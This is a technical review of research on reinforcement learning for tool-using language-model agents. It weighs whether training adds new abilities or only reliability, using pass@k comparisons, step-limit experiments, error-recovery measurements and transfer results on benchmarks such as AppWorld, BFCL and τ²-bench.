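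The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed in all 64 attempts, and the base model solved one that the trained model missed. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if the models were equally good. On 100 control problems in mathematics, each model solved three that the other missed. The base model may also be able to solve some of the questions it missed, since a question with a 1% success rate goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. And because training didn't raise the single-attempt score on these questions, the results may not apply to agents whose scores have risen.

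The contrast with SFT is clearer. A model that imitated example rollouts for the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the test questions. The RL model solved nine that the SFT model missed and missed one that the SFT model solved. Imitation also made the SFT model's attempts much more alike. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced an average of 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the RL model.

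Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, found the opposite for plain GRPO. They gave the base model more attempts at the training tasks until doubling the attempts solved no additional tasks, and treated the share solved by then as its ceiling. In four environments, including AppWorld, GRPO raised the single-attempt score towards this ceiling but not past it. In a programming environment, for example, the base model solved 69% of the tasks at least once in 2,048 attempts, and the best standard method reached 64%.

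Szot and colleagues argue that GRPO can't learn from a task on which every rollout fails. Their method, SGE, has the model write a strategy before each action and samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the action. In some rollouts it also shows the model a strategy that failed or succeeded earlier. SGE reached 73% in the programming environment, above the base model's ceiling. In AppWorld its single-attempt score stayed below the ceiling, but with many attempts it solved more of the training tasks than the base model. The AppWorld training set had only 36 tasks, all easy, so one task is worth 2.8 points.

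They also tested Qwen3-8B on 57 easy AppWorld tasks that it had not trained on. The base model scored 47.8%. Over three training runs, GRPO averaged 49.3% with a standard error of 5.0 points, and SGE averaged 66.6% with a standard error of 2.9. GRPO's gain over the base model could easily be due to chance, while SGE's lead over GRPO is barely statistically significant. But this GRPO baseline used groups of eight and 128 rollouts per update, compared with 2,880 rollouts in CANOPY, so plain GRPO might score higher with more rollouts.

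### Why four attempts can't settle it

Pu and colleagues argue that CANOPY added new ability. Their trained Qwen3-14B completed 86.9% of AppWorld's test-normal tasks in one attempt, while the base model completed 58.9% of them at least once in four attempts. On test-challenge, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. Both models had the same enlarged interaction budget.

The 28-point gap on test-normal shows that training is worth much more than three extra attempts, but not that the base model was incapable of the remaining tasks. In a single attempt the base model averaged 32.4%. Two very different models would fit both of its scores:

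| Hypothetical base model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves 62% of tasks at a rate of 52%, and never solves the rest | 32% | 59% | 62% |
| Solves 52% of tasks at a rate of 58%, and the rest at a rate of 5% | 33% | 59% | 98% |

If the first row is right, training taught the agent to solve many tasks that the base model couldn't. If the second is right, the base model could already solve nearly every task, and training made it reliable. Four attempts per task can't distinguish the two, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time.

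Other evidence makes the second row plausible. In LOOP, the untrained model solved nearly all training tasks when allowed repeated attempts. In CANOPY, groups without a success soon disappeared during training, so the model could solve nearly every training task at least occasionally early on. Both results come from training tasks, so running the untrained Qwen3-14B at least 64 times on each test task would be a much better check.

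The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any sequence of calls some small probability, so whether a task counts as solvable depends on how many attempts the tester allows. An agent that goes from one success in 1,000 attempts to 800 has, in practice, gained a new ability. Reliability is also valuable in itself, since someone who asks an agent to pay Alice can't let it make four independent attempts and keep the best one.

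### The lead depends on the step limit

An agent's chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many steps it may take in each. Zhai and colleagues therefore proposed Pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each is limited to $T$ steps. A question that needs two searches in order is hard to answer with $T=1$, however large $k$ is, because the agent can't use the first result to write a second query.

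Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, varied both numbers for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their four main environments were

- BFCL's multi-turn tasks, with up to 24 steps;
- DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, sees which tests failed and tries again, up to ten times;
- InterCode-SQL, where it writes database queries, also up to ten times;
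- FrozenLake, where it finds a path across a grid in at most 70 moves.

For BFCL, the agents trained in EnvFactory's synthetic environments, not on BFCL's own tasks. The prompt always included the step limit and the number of steps left.

With the full step limit, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models in all four environments as the number of attempts rose to 128. This is better evidence of new ability than CANOPY's results, which used four attempts. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Szot and colleagues, who allowed up to 2,048 attempts in their programming environment, because a lead at 128 attempts could still disappear with more attempts.

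Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and lowered the step limit. The table shows the percentage of BFCL tasks that each model passed at least once. BudgetMix is their modified training method.

| Model and training | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | 24 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 3.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.5 | 17.6 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
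| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with BudgetMix | 8.5 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.8 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 3.8 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with BudgetMix | 10.5 | 33.0 | 43.2 | 47.2 |

When allowed 18 or 24 steps, models trained with ordinary GRPO scored 4 to 10 points higher than the base models. With six steps, they scored lower than the base models by a point or less, which could be chance. Six steps are also too few for many BFCL tasks, since the reference solutions in the base category average 5.7 calls. But Zhu and colleagues used the reference solutions to estimate the highest possible score at each limit, and both models were still well below it.

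DeepCoder-MT gives stronger evidence of a reversal, because a good enough program can pass on the first submission. At a quarter of the usual limit, GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 34.0% to 29.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 42.8% to 31.5%. At the full limit, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 48.3% to 59.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 56.8% to 66.5%.

The BFCL scores are low for eight attempts. In the *EnvFactory* experiments, untrained Qwen3-4B passed 33.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, so the set-up here must have been harder, perhaps because it allowed only one action per step. Comparisons between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

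### Single actions and recovery from errors

If the trained agent chose better actions at every step, it should also outperform the base model when both have few steps. To check this, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states from rollouts of both the base and the trained Qwen3-4B. From each state, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared the average quality. In DeepCoder-MT, they measured quality as the share of unit tests the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

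The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states. They tended to be worse early in a rollout and better later. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

The result was very different just after a mistake, when the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of the FrozenLake states and 67.3% of the DeepCoder-MT states. Zhu and colleagues created these mistakes by moving the FrozenLake agent away from its goal and by having a smaller model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from the same mistakes to the end, the trained model succeeded more often in FrozenLake (51.3% against 38.6%) and in DeepCoder-MT (38.5% against 22.9%).

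These step-level measurements do not cover BFCL, which has no exact way to grade a single call. A narrower test on BFCL used 191 unfinished rollouts that contained a failed tool call. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. In one example, it removed an argument that the function didn't accept. The difference in correction rates is unlikely to be due to chance, so better error recovery probably accounts for some of the gain on BFCL. It is not known how the quality of ordinary BFCL calls changed.

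The lower quality of early actions may not be a flaw. GRPO's reward was the same whether the agent succeeded on its second submission or its tenth, so submitting a rough first program to see which tests fail did not reduce the reward. The FrozenLake measure also discounts later rewards by 5% per step, so it penalizes detours that the training reward ignored. The trained agents may have learned to try something, read the result and correct it, which is a good strategy when steps are plentiful and mistakes are reversible. It would be a bad strategy for sending money, but a high BFCL score would not reveal it because BFCL's checker largely ignores extra calls.

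Zhu and colleagues also suggest that training teaches the model to combine familiar actions into long sequences that the base model would rarely produce. On BFCL and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the base model gave similar probabilities to its own actions and to the trained model's. But the trained model's complete rollouts were far more probable under the trained model than under the base model.

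This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any policy tends to give its own rollouts a higher probability than a different policy does, and the differences add up over many steps. Unlike the comparison of single actions, the comparison of whole rollouts also includes the model's reasoning, so the change could be mostly in how the model reasons before it acts.

Zhai and colleagues propose something similar for their search agent. The base model could predict the trained model's search queries better than its reasoning, which suggests to them that training mainly changed how the agent used the results. But reasoning is usually harder to predict than queries anyway. When they combined one model's searches with the other's final reasoning, the differences were too small to tell whether the searches or the reasoning mattered more.

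### Training with different step limits

BudgetMix changes only the step limit used in training. For each group of rollouts, the trainer picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, in 10% increments, and states it in the prompt. A rollout that doesn't finish within the limit gets a reward of zero. When the limit is tight, the agent has no steps to spare for retries, so its early actions matter more.

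On BFCL with a limit of six steps, BudgetMix raised the GRPO-trained 4B model's score from 2.5% to 8.5% and the 8B model's from 3.8% to 10.5%. With the full 24 steps, it added 0.6 points for the 4B model and 2.2 for the 8B model. The pattern was similar when Zhu and colleagues trained with PPO or with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares single steps. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, but the gains under tight limits appeared in all four environments, so they are probably real.

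Besides taking better early actions, BudgetMix agents may have benefited from practising with many step limits. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO always saw the same stated limit, so a prompt that allowed six steps was unfamiliar to them. But BudgetMix also improved individual actions in DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake, so it probably did more than teach agents to respond to the stated limit.

Finer-grained rewards helped less on BFCL than in FrozenLake, where rewarding each move by its exact value greatly reduced the dependence on a high step limit. Exact values are not available on BFCL, and PPO and GiGPO did little better than ordinary GRPO there when the step limit was low.

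### Giving the agent more steps than in training

Pu and colleagues trained their agent with limits of 50 steps and about 32,000 tokens, then tested the same checkpoint with limits of 100 steps and about 61,000 tokens. Its score, averaged over four attempts per task, rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on test-normal and from 54.6% to 66.1% on test-challenge. The gain was concentrated on the hardest tasks and on those with unfamiliar apps.

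Pu and colleagues enlarged the budget, but they also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 0.6 and excluded unlikely tokens, which could account for some of the improvement. The step limit probably mattered more than the token limit, because during training the average rollout took 42.5 of the 50 steps, while the token limit cut off only 0.18% of rollouts.

The untrained model gained even more on test-normal, where its score rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. This cut the trained agent's lead from 56.7 points to 50.8, whereas Zhu and colleagues generally found that the lead grew with more steps. The trained agent had less room to improve, and a lower temperature may help an untrained model more because its outputs are more varied. Testing the old sampling settings with the new budget would distinguish between these explanations.

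### Unfamiliar apps and services

Most of CANOPY's gain carried over to test-challenge, which includes unfamiliar apps. With the larger step budget, training raised the score by 50.8 points on test-normal and 46.4 on test-challenge. An agent that had only memorized how the training apps work would be very unlikely to improve this much on test-challenge. The trained agent scored 25 points lower on test-challenge than on test-normal with the smaller budget, but only 17 points lower with the larger one, so some of its apparent weakness with unfamiliar apps came from running out of steps on longer tasks.

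On BFCL, the large gains from plain GRPO that Yuan and colleagues measured on unfamiliar services were uneven across the four categories:

| Category | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 35 → 58 | 35 → 66 |
| Long context | 28 → 52 | 24 → 35 |
| Missing function | 27 → 34 | 30 → 52 |
| Missing parameter | 24 → 32 | 25 → 37 |

Both models gained much more on base tasks than on missing-parameter tasks. Carrying out complete requests seems to transfer to new services more easily than recognizing incomplete ones.

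Yuan and colleagues also trained agents with extra help from the environment, first by suggesting actions and later by returning fuller tool results. This raised most scores, but with DAPO it lowered Qwen3-4B's missing-parameter score from 41% to 34%. They suspect that the help made agents too ready to act. The evidence is mixed. In six comparisons across two models and three algorithms, the missing-parameter score fell three times, rose twice and stayed the same once. Each score is also the highest from many evaluations.

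### Other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues trained entirely in their own synthetic environments in *EnvFactory*, so even their BFCL gains are a form of transfer. They also tested on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers; τ²-bench, which has customer-service tasks; and VitaBench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. The first three rows are for SFT followed by RL.

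| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas | 1.0 → 3.1 | 4.1 → 10.0 | 5.2 → 13.8 |
| VitaBench | 1.3 → 7.3 | 7.7 → 16.0 | 16.7 → 18.7 |
| τ²-bench | 14.6 → 15.1 | 25.3 → 30.1 | 32.3 → 33.7 |
| τ²-bench, RL only | 14.7 → 18.3 | 25.3 → 24.8 | 32.3 → 29.1 |

Every overall score rose after the combined training, so the agents learned something more general than BFCL's conventions. But the gains on τ²-bench were small, and RL alone lowered the scores of the two larger models. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the user has to carry out some of the steps, the combined training lowered the score at all three model sizes. The 8B model's telecom score fell from 21.9% to 13.2%, while its airline score rose from 32% to 44%.

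This pattern may arise because the reward resembles BFCL's own checks and the RL stage used only tool-call rollouts, which gave the agents no practice in guiding a user through a procedure. In the SEAL experiments, too, little of the gain on BFCL carried over to τ²-bench.

Training on conversations with several user turns doesn't guarantee a better multi-turn score either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on two datasets of about 700 examples each, one single-turn and one multi-turn. The multi-turn data lowered its BFCL multi-turn score from 22.7% to 15.9%, while the single-turn data lowered it only to 20.2%. They suspect that the multi-turn examples contained errors that built up from step to step.

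Each dataset had only one training run. If training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, a drop of 6.8 points from a fixed base model would be barely significant at the 5% level. The result is decent evidence that this dataset hurt performance, but it doesn't show that multi-turn data usually does.

For their later RL experiments, Liu and colleagues filtered the multi-turn data more carefully. They tested for transfer on ACEBench, where the base model scored 65.4%. RL training on 2,600 examples raised the score only to 66.0%. When they enlarged the dataset to 6,000 examples and trained again from the start with the same method, the model scored 77.5%. If they enlarged the dataset because of the first ACEBench score, this 12-point gain over the base model may be somewhat inflated, since the benchmark result would have influenced their choice of training data.
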